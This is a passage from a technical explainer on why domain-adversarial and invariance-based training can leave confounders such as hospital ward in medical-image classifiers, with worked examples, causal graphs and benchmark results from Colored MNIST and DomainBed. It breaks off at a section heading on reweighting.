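The feature is "yes" for 50 scans at each hospital, so a discriminator given only this feature identifies the hospital correctly half the time, however powerful it is. Yet taking "yes" to mean intensive care and "no" to mean another ward gives the correct ward for 50 + 20 = 70 patients at A and 20 + 50 = 70 at B. No other yes-or-no feature with the same distribution at both hospitals could match the ward more often, because the error bound for marginal invariance applies to the ward as it does to the disease, and ward shares of 80% and 20% cap accuracy at 70%.

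If "yes" is taken to mean diseased, it is correct for 45 + 21 = 66 patients at A and 21 + 45 = 66 at B. At the third hospital, half the patients in each ward are diseased, so the same rule is right 50% of the time, whichever patients get a "yes". The network's predictions still depend entirely on the ward, even though it has passed the strictest possible test for hospital information.

This feature contains 0.12 bits about the ward, well under the limit of 0.72. A feature with three values can contain 0.40 bits, the most possible in this example, and still be independent of the hospital. It is "high" for 20 intensive-care patients at each hospital, "low" for 20 other patients at each, and "middle" for everyone else (60 intensive-care patients at A and 60 others at B). The information limit is therefore loose, but a feature that is independent of the hospital can still contain substantial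 information about the ward.

The table also contains a warning sign. A "yes" means a 90% chance of disease at A and 42% at B, so the feature has the same distribution at both hospitals and a different meaning at each. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, describe the general problem with a variable $t$ that marks whether an example belongs to the training data or the test data. The difference between the two splits into two parts:

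$$I(x,y;\,t)=I(x;t)+I(y;\,t\mid x)$$

The shift between domains splits into two terms. The first measures how much the inputs $x$ differ, and the second measures how much the label differs for the same input. The same split holds when the representation $z$ replaces $x$. Making $z$ independent of the domain removes the first term but does not constrain the second. Federici and colleagues point out that enforcing independence can even increase the second term.

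One objection is that this feature is contrived, because the encoder has to treat intensive-care scans from A differently from those from B. If it treated each ward alike at both hospitals, then

$$p(z\mid A)-p(z\mid B)=(0.8-0.2)\big[p(z\mid \text{intensive care})-p(z\mid \text{other})\big]$$

and perfect removal would force the bracket to zero, which would eliminate the ward too. Survival in this example therefore depends on the encoder being able to recognise the hospital, even though its output must not reveal it. Networks have that ability, as Compton and colleagues showed. Whether training arrives at such a feature is less certain. It depends on what else the scans show, because a clearly visible lesion would leave the ward with little to add.

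### A confounder measured on a scale

With a continuous confounder the trick looks less contrived. Suppose the confounder is a severity score that averages 60 at A and 40 at B, and that patients at each hospital vary around the average in the same way, with a standard deviation of 10. The score is then a hospital mean plus a within-hospital deviation $w$, and the encoder can output the deviation alone:

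$$c=\mu_d+w,\qquad z=c-\mu_d=w$$

A patient with a score of 70 at A and a patient with a score of 50 at B both get $z = 10$. The deviations have the same distribution at both hospitals, so the discriminator performs at chance, but $z$ still shows which patients are sicker than their hospital's average. If sicker patients are more likely to have the disease, $z$ remains useful for predicting it.

How much of the confounder remains depends on how strongly it correlates with the hospital. With two domains, the squared correlation $\rho^2$ is the share of the confounder's variance that comes from the difference in means, so the encoder keeps

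$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}=1-\rho^2$$

Here the hospital means lie 10 points on either side of the overall mean, which contributes a variance of 100, and the deviations within hospitals contribute another 100. The correlation between hospital and severity score is therefore 0.71, and half the variance in the score remains after hospital information is removed. If the standard deviation within hospitals were just under 5, the correlation would rise to 0.9, but 19% of the variance would remain and $z$ would still have a correlation of 0.44 with the severity score.

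Subtracting the mean is enough only because the deviations have the same distribution at every hospital. If severity varied more at A than at B, a discriminator could predict A from extreme values of $z$, and the encoder would have to rescale the deviations as well. The encoder could still preserve the ranking of patients within each hospital, because ranks have the same distribution at every hospital.

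### When the discriminator has nothing to remove

The encoder needs no such correction if the confounder is equally common in every domain. If each hospital in the two-hospital example instead had 50 intensive-care patients and 50 others, with the same disease rates in each ward as before, an encoder could output the ward itself. This output would have the same distribution at A and B and predict the disease correctly for 90% of patients at both, but it would still fail at the third hospital.

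Raising $\lambda$ would make no difference, since the discriminator's loss is already at its maximum. Separate discriminators for each label would also find no difference between the hospitals, because 90% of diseased patients are in intensive care at both. Comparing what the feature means at A and B would not help either, because the disease risk in intensive care is 90% at each. No method that relies only on differences between these two hospitals can therefore identify the ward as the problem.

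### Colored MNIST

In the best-known test of this kind, a confounder-like variable is equally common in every domain, but its link to the label varies. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built the test in *Invariant Risk Minimization* from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labeled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A network that identifies every digit correctly can therefore predict the label correctly only 75% of the time.

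They then coloured each image red or green to match its final label, except in 20% of cases in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Colour therefore predicts the label with 85% accuracy on the pooled training data, better than the digit does, but with 10% accuracy in the test domain. About half the images in each domain are red, so colour alone contains practically no information about the domain.

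Colour in this dataset is an effect of the label, so causally it is a shortcut, like the chest drain, and not a confounder. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduced variants in which a confounder or the selection of examples creates the link between colour and label. The distinction makes no difference to the discriminator, which depends only on how $z$ is distributed in each domain.

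*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the digit's group and one for its colour, which makes the effect of marginal invariance easy to calculate. The two bits agree for 65% of images in one training domain and 70% in the other. A representation with both bits therefore contains a little information about the domain, while colour alone contains none. An encoder can achieve perfect invariance by discarding either bit. Training accuracy is ten points lower if it keeps the digit instead of the colour, so minimising the label loss wrongly favours keeping the colour.

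Experimental results agree with the arithmetic. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods under identical conditions in the DomainBed test suite. They trained on two of the three Colored MNIST domains and tested on the third, trying 20 random choices of settings for each method. The table shows accuracy on the domain with reversed colours when they chose the settings using data from that domain. No real developer would have that data.

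| Method | What it tries to equalise across domains | Accuracy on reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 30.0% |
| Domain-adversarial | Distribution of $z$ | 29.3% |
| CORAL | Mean and covariance of $z$ | 29.4% |
| MMD | Distribution of $z$, by a kernel distance | 50.2% |
| Class-conditional adversarial | Distribution of $z$ within each label | 40.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Best classifier on top of $z$ | 65.2% |

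Domain-adversarial training did no better than ordinary training. MMD did better, but a network could match its score of 50% by guessing, so the score isn't evidence that the network had learned to recognize the digits.

Without that privileged choice of settings, the differences nearly vanish. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, average accuracy over the three possible test domains was 52.0% for ordinary training, 51.5% for domain-adversarial training and 51.9% for the class-conditional version. The differences are small because this way of choosing favours networks that use colour, which score about 85% on such held-out data, while networks that ignore colour cannot exceed 75%.

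Later papers report similar results. *HMOE* (2022) reports a score of 10.1% for domain-adversarial training on the reversed domain, which is what a network using only colour would score. In *Moment Alignment* (2025), four methods, including ordinary training and CORAL, scored between 10.0% and 10.6% on that domain when their settings were chosen on the training domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues reported 17.1% accuracy for ordinary training and 66.9% for invariant risk minimisation, close to the 73.0% of a network trained only on grey images. These figures can't be compared directly with DomainBed's, because DomainBed runs the dataset under very different settings, as *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes. The success of invariant risk minimisation also depended on tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues picked their settings from 50 random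 trials and arrived at a penalty weight of about 91,000. In DomainBed, with settings chosen on the training domains, invariant risk minimisation averaged 51.8%, no better than ordinary training.

Colored MNIST shows that domain-adversarial training can leave a misleading feature untouched. It cannot show how often this happens with real data, because its makers chose a feature that is equally common in every domain and predicts the label better than the digit does.

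### More domains

Training on twenty hospitals instead of two doesn't necessarily make a confounder easier to remove, because the number of domains matters less for domain-adversarial training than their composition. The limit $H(c\mid d)$ is an average of the uncertainty within each domain, so adding hospitals that each mix intensive care with other wards doesn't push it towards zero. If all twenty hospitals had an 80 to 20 or 20 to 80 split, the limit would still be 0.72 bits. In Colored MNIST, a hundred training domains could each have a different error rate for colour, and every one would still be half red.

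When the confounder's frequency varies between hospitals, adding more hospitals makes the encoder's task harder. The encoder has to correct for each hospital separately, and a network with limited capacity might drop the ward instead, but nothing guarantees that it will. Treating each ward as its own domain would be more effective, because perfectly removing domain information would then remove the ward too. This is only possible if the ward was recorded.

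Additional domains are more useful to methods that compare how features relate to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariant risk minimisation finds the right predictor in certain linear problems if there are enough domains and they differ in sufficiently varied ways. Two training domains were enough in Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label differed between them. If that link were the same in every training domain, these methods would also have no basis for discarding colour.

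### Matching within each label

Class-conditional invariance can detect some confounders that marginal invariance misses. In Colored MNIST, 80% of images with a given label have the colour associated with that label in one training domain and 90% in the other, so a discriminator for that label can use colour to tell the domains apart. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that class-conditional matching could in principle solve the task as well as their own method.

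The signal is weak, though. Given the colour, the best such discriminator identifies the domain 55% of the time. In the two-bit version, adding colour to the digit provides 0.30 bits about the label but gives the discriminators only 0.014 bits about the domain. Discarding colour is therefore better than keeping it only if $\lambda$ is above about 21. This may partly explain why the class-conditional method reached only 40.5% in DomainBed. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) reports a worse result for a version that matches distributions by MMD, which reached 29.4% under a colour shift, against 30.9% for ordinary training. The paper's own method reached 70.4%, but it used the recorded colour of each training image.

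Even under perfect class-conditional invariance, a representation can keep information about the confounder, up to a limit like the earlier one, $I(z;c\mid y)\le H(c\mid d,y)$. At the original two hospitals, for example, the feature could be "yes" for 78% of A's intensive-care scans and none of its others, and for all of B's intensive-care scans and 22% of its others. As before, the encoder ignores the disease when it chooses within a ward. The feature is then "yes" for 76% of diseased patients and 24% of healthy ones at both hospitals, so a separate discriminator for each label can identify the hospital no better than chance. The feature matches the ward 82% of the time and the disease 76% of the time, but at the third hospital it is right about the disease for half the patients. In this example, class-conditional invariance keeps more information about the ward than marginal invariance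 did, when the feature matched the ward 70% of the time and the disease 66%.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives a counterexample with a different cause. The label is positive when a stable quantity $x_c$ is at least zero. The network's inputs are $x_1 = x_c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, where the offset $\alpha$ is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain. In the first domain, $x_c$ lies between 1 and 3 for positive examples and between −2 and 0 for negative ones. In the second, it lies between 0 and 2 for positives and between −3 and −1 for negatives. Adding the offsets puts $x_1$ between 2 and 4 for positives and between −1 and 1 for negatives in both domains.

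A network that uses only $x_1$ thus satisfies class-conditional invariance exactly, and a cut-off of 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. In the test domain, the positives lie between 0 and 2, so the network identifies a quarter of them and its overall accuracy is 62.5%. The correct representation, $x_1 - x_2$, gives 100% accuracy in all three domains but violates class-conditional invariance, because this stable quantity has a different distribution in each domain.

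Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional matching leads to a generalisable classifier if the stable feature has the same distribution within each label in every domain. Their experiment suggests that this condition is not enough in practice. They trained networks on data with an easy feature, which had no noise in one training domain and noise in 10% of cases in the other, and a harder feature that was equally reliable everywhere. The easy feature was always noisy in the test domain. Accuracy there was 57.6% for ordinary training, 53.0% for domain-adversarial training and 55.9% for its class-conditional version, but results varied too much between runs for this ranking to mean much. A method that matched examples by the true value of the harder feature reached 77.8%. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that networks learn the easy feature first and then keep it, because they can shift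 its distribution to satisfy the invariance constraint.

Federici and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on altered versions of Colored MNIST. When they made certain digits more common in some domains, class-conditional matching failed because the mix of digits within a label now differed between domains. When they made one label more common in some domains, class-conditional matching was the best criterion in theory, but its adversarial implementation was too unstable to achieve the benefit in practice. Kaur and colleagues prove more generally that no single independence constraint is right for every dataset, because the right one depends on how the misleading variable and the label came to be associated.

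## Causal graphs that connect domain, confounder and label

A causal graph makes explicit how we assume the misleading variable and the label became associated, so we can derive the right independence constraint from it.

### Paths, back doors and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the two-hospital example, the hospital affects which ward a patient is likely to be in, the ward affects both the disease and the image, and the disease affects the image.

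Association can travel along a path of arrows regardless of which way they point. It passes through an intermediate variable ($a \rightarrow b \rightarrow c$) or a common cause ($a \leftarrow b \rightarrow c$), and holding $b$ fixed blocks it. A common effect ($a \rightarrow b \leftarrow c$) blocks the path, and holding $b$ fixed unblocks it. Suppose a hospital admits people with pneumonia or a broken leg, and the two are unrelated in the population. Among admitted patients, those without a broken leg are more likely to have pneumonia, because they must have had another reason to be admitted. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked.

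A back-door path from one variable to another starts with an arrow into the first variable. Portable scanners don't cause pneumonia, but the two are associated through the path scanner $\leftarrow$ ward $\rightarrow$ pneumonia. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$, sets a variable from outside, which deletes the arrows into it. If technicians chose the scanner by tossing a coin, this association would disappear. If the ward is recorded, adjusting for it can block the same path without an intervention.

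In the four graphs that follow, a stable feature is a part of the input that the misleading association doesn't reach.

### A hidden common cause of domain and label

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, assume that a hidden variable $c$ affects both the domain $d$ and the label $y$:

$$d \leftarrow c \rightarrow y, \qquad d \rightarrow h_d \rightarrow x \leftarrow h_y \leftarrow y$$

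In one example, the data are animal photographs and the domain is the landscape. The country affects which animals and landscapes a photographer sees, so Swiss pictures tend to show cows on green pasture. The features $h_d$ come from the landscape, such as its colours, and the features $h_y$ from the animal, such as its shape. A network trained in the ordinary way is likely to use both kinds of features.

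The stable feature is $h_y$. One path connects it to the domain, $h_y \leftarrow y \leftarrow c \rightarrow d$, and holding the label fixed blocks it. The other path runs through $x$, a common effect, and is blocked already. Class-conditional invariance therefore follows and marginal invariance doesn't, because the first path is open when the label varies. If $\pi_d$ is the share of positive labels in domain $d$ and $z$ contains only $h_y$, then

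$$\frac{p(y{=}1 \mid z,d)}{p(y{=}0 \mid z,d)}=\frac{p(z\mid y{=}1)}{p(z\mid y{=}0)}\cdot\frac{\pi_d}{1-\pi_d}$$

The domain changes the odds only through the label frequency, so the feature ranks examples equally well everywhere, although its probabilities need recalibrating.

This graph is unusually favorable to class-conditional methods because the confounder affects the image only through the domain or the label. Perfect class-conditional invariance therefore removes all information about $c$ from $z$ beyond what the label provides. The graph doesn't fit cases where the ward directly changes images within a single hospital.

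Intervening on the domain would also solve the problem, but it would require physically changing the scene, for example by moving a cow into a desert. Ilse and colleagues propose imitating an intervention on $h_d$ by randomly altering the images, for example their colours. To choose among ten kinds of alteration, they train a classifier to identify the domain after each one and keep the alteration that makes it least accurate. They acknowledge that a developer usually can't check whether the alterations cover all of $h_d$, or whether they also damage $h_y$.

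### A confounder whose distribution varies by domain

Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Generalization and Invariances in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding*, study hidden variables that affect the input and the label directly. In the simplest such graph, the domain changes the distribution of the confounder and the input causes the label:

$$d \rightarrow c, \qquad c \rightarrow x, \qquad c \rightarrow y, \qquad x \rightarrow y$$

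A predictor that uses the whole input is not guaranteed either form of invariance. The path $d \rightarrow c \rightarrow x$ is open whether or not the label is fixed. The path $d \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$ also stays open when the input is fixed, so the same $x$ can imply a different label in each domain.

Suppose the confounder does not affect part of the input, $x_s$. The only path from $x_s$ to the domain is $x_s \rightarrow y \leftarrow c \leftarrow d$, which is blocked at the label, so $x_s$ satisfies marginal invariance. It generally violates class-conditional invariance, because conditioning on the label, a common effect of $x_s$ and $c$, opens the path. Matching domains within each label can therefore penalise $x_s$, even though it is the right feature to use. However, a feature that satisfies marginal invariance can still carry information about the confounder, as the intensive-care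 feature did.

### A label that causes the input

In medical imaging the disease usually changes the picture, so the arrow runs from $y$ to $x$. Suppose the confounder affects both, and the domain affects the confounder:

$$d \rightarrow c \rightarrow y, \qquad c \rightarrow x \leftarrow y$$

The path lesion $\leftarrow y \leftarrow c \leftarrow d$ connects the hospital to a lesion that depends only on the disease. Fixing the label blocks this path, so the lesion satisfies class-conditional invariance with respect to the hospital, and also with respect to the ward, because the ward lies on the same path.

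The second condition is more demanding. In the two-hospital example, a yes-or-no feature fully satisfied class-conditional invariance across hospitals but still failed at the third hospital. Among diseased patients, the feature was "yes" for about 82% of those in intensive care and 18% of the others. A discriminator trained to predict the ward would have detected this difference, but one trained to predict the hospital could not.

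### An association created by selection

Domain and label can also be unrelated in the population but become associated through the way examples are selected for the dataset. Selection $s$ is then a common effect of domain and label, $d \rightarrow s \leftarrow y$, and every example in the dataset has $s = 1$.

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each have 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients. At both, a certain finding is visible on the scans of 80 diseased and 20 healthy patients. The first hospital archives the scans of all its diseased patients and a random 25 of the healthy, and the second does the reverse. The finding now appears in 85 of 125 archived scans at the first hospital (68%) and 40 of 125 at the second (32%), so a requirement of marginal invariance would rule it out as a feature. Class-conditional invariance holds, because the finding appears in 80% of diseased and 20%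 of healthy patients in both archives, as it must when selection depends only on the domain and the label.

In the early COVID-19 collections, selection was so extreme that each label had only one source, which left class-conditional matching with nothing to compare.

| Why domain and label are associated | Stable feature | Invariance across domains that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | Effect of the label only | Class-conditional |
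| Confounder of input and label varies by domain; input causes label | Part of the input the confounder doesn't reach, if there is one | Marginal for that part; neither for the whole input |
| Confounder varies by domain; label causes input | Effect of the label only | Class-conditional |
| Selection by domain and label | Any feature related to the domain only through the label | Class-conditional |

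Marginal invariance also holds in the three class-conditional rows if the label is equally common in every domain.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, begin with individual examples. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" shouldn't change whether a program classes a review as favourable. Let $a$ be an attribute that ought not to matter, and let $x(a)$ be the input as it would have been with that value of $a$ and everything else unchanged. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if, with probability one,

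$$\hat{y}\big(x(a)\big)=\hat{y}\big(x(a')\big)\quad\text{for all values } a, a'$$

Nobody observes both versions of a naturally written review, so this definition can't be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive independences that every such predictor must satisfy. If the label causes the input, the prediction must be independent of $a$ within each label. If the input causes the label, and $a$ and the label are confounded but not subject to selection, the prediction must be independent of $a$ overall. If the association comes from selection instead, the condition is again independence within each label, provided the association is purely spurious. (That means the part of the input unaffected by $a$ would be enough to predict the label once $a$ is known.)

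These conditions apply to the attribute, not the domain label. For reviews, the attribute might be the star rating and the domain the website. Veitch and colleagues show that the same within-label condition holds for the domain when the label causes the input and the domain shifts an observed common cause of the attribute and the label. They call this match "essentially a coincidence", since nobody needs a prediction to stay the same when a review moves to another website.

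One test of the theory used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on Amazon clothing reviews. Altered spellings of "the" and "a" carried an attribute correlated with the review score. Here the label causes the text. Switching the spellings changed 1.4% of the predictions of the model penalised for dependence within each label. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough for good stability greatly reduced accuracy.

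With natural text, the wrong penalty could be worse than none. When the task was to predict whether a product carried the tag "Clothing", with sentiment as the attribute, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. On a task where the text caused the label, which was whether readers had voted a review helpful, only the marginal penalty improved accuracy under a shift. Without a penalty, the model for that task fell below chance when the link between sentiment and label reversed. Veitch and colleagues knew the right graph in these tests because they had created the associations themselves by subsampling and by adjusting the threshold for a helpful review.

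The independences are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. The accompanying guarantee compares only counterfactually invariant predictors. Under the stated conditions, the one that performs best on the training data also performs best in the new domain. The domains must share a causal graph and a label frequency, and if the input causes the label under confounding, the confounder's effect on the label must be additive. A predictor that isn't counterfactually invariant may do better, because invariance can discard information that is useful in every domain.

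### A linear example in which the causal predictor loses

It seems natural to hope that a network which learned the true causes of the label would be safe everywhere. Bellot and van der Schaar have a small counterexample, with a hidden confounder $c$ and two observed inputs:

$$x_2=-c+e_2,\qquad y=x_2+3c+e_y,\qquad x_1=y+x_2+e_1$$

The variables $c$ and $e_y$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ have variance 1 in one training domain and 2 in the other. Only $x_2$ causes the label, with a coefficient of 1, so the causal predictor is $\hat{y}=x_2$. It leaves out $3c+e_y$, so its mean squared error is $9+1=10$.

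Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives approximately $\hat{y}=0.81x_1-0.85x_2$, with an error of only 1.2. The small network that Bellot and van der Schaar trained reached 0.91 and −1.02. These coefficients have no valid causal interpretation, since $x_1$ is an effect of the label and the coefficient on $x_2$ has the wrong sign. They still predict well because the third equation rearranges to $x_1-x_2=y+e_1$, so the difference between the inputs is a noisy measurement of the label, which already includes whatever the confounder contributed.

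If the confounder's mean moves to $m$ in a new domain, the causal predictor's error becomes $10+9m^2$ and the pooled predictor's becomes about $1.2+0.12m^2$, while the error of the difference $x_1-x_2$ stays at 1.5. The next table uses a shift of 5, with the noise variance at its training average of 1.5.

| Predictor | Error in training | Confounder's mean rises by 5 | $x_1$ reads 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
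| Causal, $x_2$ | 10 | 235 | 10 |
| Pooled least squares | 1.2 | 4.1 | 17.6 |
| Difference, $x_1-x_2$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 26.5 |

The causal predictor is a safe choice if the new hospital's equipment measures $x_1$ differently, but a terrible one if its patients differ in the confounder. Calling a predictor "robust" is therefore meaningful here only if the shift is specified.

Bellot and van der Schaar also propose a training method. Minimising the average loss brings its gradient to zero, and they argue that under hidden confounding this makes a model explain variation that the inputs can't properly account for. Their penalty instead favours solutions whose gradients are the same size in every domain, even if they aren't zero. With a very large penalty, the method recovers coefficients of 0.01 and 0.95, close to the causal values of 0 and 1, which the table shows has both benefits and drawbacks.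 For the method to handle a later shift, the training domains must already differ in the direction of that shift. When they differed in the confounder's mean (0 in one and 1 in the other), the method's error stayed stable as the mean rose to 5.

In their most relevant test on real data, they predicted five-year survival after heart failure. They deleted age from the records to create a hidden confounder, trained on four medical studies, and tested on a fifth with a different age distribution. Accuracy was 79.9% for their method, 75.3% for ordinary training and 73.9% for domain-adversarial training. This supports the idea for one confounder, age, which they chose because it strongly predicted death.

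### Another domain's inputs as an instrument

Economists have an older way to recover a causal relationship despite a hidden confounder. They look for an instrument, a variable $v$ that is related to the input, affects the label only through the input, and is independent of the confounder. In the first stage they predict $x$ from $v$. In the second they regress the label on the predicted $x$, which varies only because $v$ does and so carries none of the confounding. For a linear relationship $y=\lambda x+u$, where $u$ contains the confounder, the estimates with plenty of data approach

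$$\hat\lambda_{\text{ordinary}}\to\lambda+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},\qquad \hat\lambda_{\text{instrument}}\to\lambda+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v,u)}{\mathrm{Cov}(v,x)}=\lambda$$

In the linear example, regressing $y$ on $x_2$ alone gives $1-3/2.5=-0.2$ instead of 1. A valid instrument would recover the 1.

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders*, use the inputs from one domain as an instrument for the inputs from another. They assume that a shared factor, such as an animal's size and limbs, affects the inputs in every domain, while a factor specific to each domain confounds that domain's inputs and labels. The inputs from domain B then vary with those from domain A through the shared factor, but are independent of A's confounder. A network first learns the distribution of A's inputs given B's, and a classifier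 then predicts A's labels from this distribution. They prove that in a linear model the estimate converges to the true relationship.

The proof requires the confounder to be independent of the shared factor, and its effect on the label to be additive. Yuan and colleagues admit that the first assumption can fail, since lambs tend to be photographed on grass. A more basic difficulty is that the two stages need matched pairs, and a photograph in one collection has no natural partner in another. Yuan and colleagues pair images that have the same label. But the label depends partly on A's confounder, so choosing B's image by label can link the instrument to that confounder, and the method requires the two to be independent.

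On PACS, their method averaged 84.4%, against 81.6% for the same system without the instrument stages and 79.9% for ordinary training. On OfficeHome, the figures were 64.2%, 61.9% and 60.5%. Yuan and colleagues chose their settings using held-out images from the test domain, and copied the ordinary-training figures from an earlier paper. The gains may well be real, but they don't establish that the network found a causal relationship. Even if it did, the linear example shows that a shift in the confounder could still ruin the predictions.

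### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation puts no condition on how $z$ is distributed. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training domain at once. With $R_d$ for the average loss in domain $d$, the problem is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\sum_d R_d(g\circ f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\in\arg\min_{g'}R_d(g'\circ f)\ \text{ for every } d$$

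For the usual losses, the best classifier outputs the average label at each $z$. The constraint therefore requires $\mathbb{E}[y\mid z,d]$ to be the same in every domain, at least for values of $z$ that occur in each. If the label is binary, this means $y$ is independent of $d$ given $z$. Domain-adversarial training aims to make $z$ independent of $d$, which neither implies nor follows from this condition.

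Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with another pair of inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The variance of $x_1$ is $\sigma^2$, the label is $x_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $x_2$ is the label plus noise of variance 1. The value of $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives $x_2$ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, whereas a regression on $x_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Only $x_1$ has a stable relationship with the label. But its variance doubles between domains, so requiring marginal invariance would exclude it, as would requiring its distribution to match across domains at each value of the label.

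The constrained problem is hard to solve, so in practice they multiply the network's output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalise the squared gradient of each domain's loss with respect to $w$:

$$\sum_d\Big[R_d(f)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R_d(w\cdot f)\big\|^2_{\,w=1}\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the entire predictor. If scaling all its outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the predictor isn't optimal there and incurs a penalty.

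The condition suits only some graphs. In the archives created by selection, 80 of the 85 scans with the finding at the first hospital came from patients with the disease (94%), compared with 20 of 40 at the second (50%). Invariant risk minimisation would treat the finding as unstable, although it separates diseased from healthy patients equally well at both hospitals. The same problem arises wherever the label causes the input and label frequencies differ between domains. Bellot and van der Schaar point out that hidden confounding is also a problem, because if the mean of an additive confounder varies between domains, the average label at a given $z$ may vary whatever the representation.

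Even where the condition is right, training may not find the right features. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the main generalisation theorem for invariant risk minimisation covers only linear encoders with linear classifiers. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed the method in a model built to suit it. In this model, label frequencies are the same in every domain. The stable features are normally distributed around a mean that depends only on the label, and the $d_e$ unstable features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on both the label and the domain. The input is an invertible function of all these features, and the training data are unlimited.

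If that function is linear and there are more than $d_e$ training domains, invariant risk minimisation recovers the stable features exactly. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features has a lower training loss than the correct predictor. Colored MNIST has one unstable feature and two training domains, so it has enough domains, though the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. A developer with five hospitals and dozens of unstable image features has too few.

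The result is worse for nonlinear functions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor comes very close to the optimum of the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the correct predictor on the training distribution. But in a domain whose unstable features have sufficiently different means, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on nearly every example. If the unstable correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty can't prevent this because it constrains the predictor only where there are training data. The theorem doesn't establish how often gradient descent would find such a predictor, but it does mean that a near-perfect score on the objective guarantees very little about performance at a hospital whose data differ greatly from the training data. The same argument applies to several later variants of the method.

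### How far data can distinguish the graphs

Data from a single domain can't show whether the label causes the input, because any joint distribution can be written either as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$ or as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the label as generating the stable features in their model, but note that the reverse description fits equally well.

Data from several domains help narrow down the graph, because we can see which factor changes. In the archive example, $p(x\mid y)$ is constant and $p(y\mid x)$ isn't, which counts against a graph where the domain affects only the input and the input causes the label. But the same 250 scans could have come from two hospitals that archived every patient, if some common cause made diseased patients four times as common as healthy ones at one hospital and a quarter as common at the other. No statistical test on those scans could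 distinguish this explanation from selection, but class-conditional invariance is appropriate under either one.

Other ambiguities do affect the choice of method. If $p(y\mid x)$ differs between hospitals, a hidden confounder may have shifted, or one hospital's labelling software may count "possible pneumonia" as positive, as Mount Sinai's did. The first problem calls for information about the patients and the second for better labels.

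Veitch and colleagues conclude that the causal structure has to come from knowledge of the subject. Much of that knowledge consists of ordinary facts, such as who chose the scans, which wards use the portable machine, and whether doctors wrote the label before or after seeing the image. Recording a suspected confounder, such as the ward, is better still, because a developer can then test directly whether a representation is related to it.

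## Balancing the confounder across labels

If the developer knows the ward for each scan, they can change the training data so that the ward no longer predicts the disease, which is more direct than testing the representation. Confounder balancing does this by giving some scans more weight or sampling them more often. Recognising intensive care alone then does not help a network trained on the balanced data predict the disease.

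### Weights borrowed from treatment studies

Statisticians developed balancing to estimate a treatment's effect from records where the treatment was not assigned at random. If doctors gave a drug to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and to 20 of 100 mildly ill ones, comparing everyone who took the drug with everyone who didn't would mostly compare severe cases with mild ones. A patient's propensity score is the probability of receiving the treatment given the patient's other characteristics, here 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. Balancing weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that patient actually had. The 80 severe patients on the drug get a weight of 1.25 and the 20 without it a weight of 5, so each group stands for 100 severe cases. The same happens with the mild cases, so severity can no longer explain a difference in recovery. In *Stable Prediction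 across Unknown Environments*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) trace this use of propensity scores to a 1983 paper by Rosenbaum and Rubin.

To balance a confounder $c$ for a classifier, let the label $y$ take the place of the treatment. We want a distribution $Q$ in which the confounder and the label are independent, each is as common as before, and scans with a given ward and diagnosis look as they did before:

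$$Q(x,y,c)=P(x\mid y,c)\,P(y)\,P(c)=P(x,y,c)\cdot\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

The fraction at the end is each example's weight. It equals $P(y)/P(y\mid c)$, which is the label's overall frequency multiplied by the inverse propensity weight, with the label as treatment.

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) calls this joint balancing. A developer can do it by multiplying each example's loss by its weight, drawing examples in proportion to their weights, discarding examples from the larger groups or repeating examples from the smaller ones. Making the labels equally common is a different operation that doesn't make the label independent of the confounder.

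### The two-hospital example, reweighted

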